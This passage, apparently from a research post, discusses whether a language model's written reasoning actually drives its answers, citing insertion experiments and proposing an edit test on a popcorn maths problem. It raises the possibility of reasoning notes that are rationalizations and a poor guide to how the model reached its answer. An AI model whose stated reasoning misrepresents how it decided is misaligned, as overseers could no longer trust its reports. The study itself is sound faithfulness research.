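Other experiments support the opposing view, that the reasoning text affects the outcome. When Hao and colleagues inserted reasons to leave an item off a list, for example, the outcome changed. The gain from D1 to D2 on school maths would also be hard to explain if the text after the inserted phrase had no effect on the answer.

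StreamingThinker's live input also helps when the question comes last, because notes the model writes before the question arrives can't be rationalizations of an answer it has already picked. We can't rule this out for an ordinary trace, since the model has the whole problem before it starts writing.

The two cases are compatible, because text can change an answer without explaining it. Inserting the phrase at D2 clearly improves the answers, but accuracy alone can't show whether the gain comes from the content of the two subtractions or just from the extra computation involved in writing more.

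A small edit to the notes could test whether the model works from them. In the popcorn problem, someone could change the total in the last note from 1,375 to 1,365 and Yusuf's share from 550 to 546, then let the model continue. If it works from its notes, it should answer 273. If it still answers 275, it went back to the problem, and the notes are a poor guide to how it got its answer. Running the edit at D1 and at D2 would also show whether writing the last steps ties the answer more closely to the notes. The unit-end tokens make these edits easy to automate because they mark where each note begins and ends.
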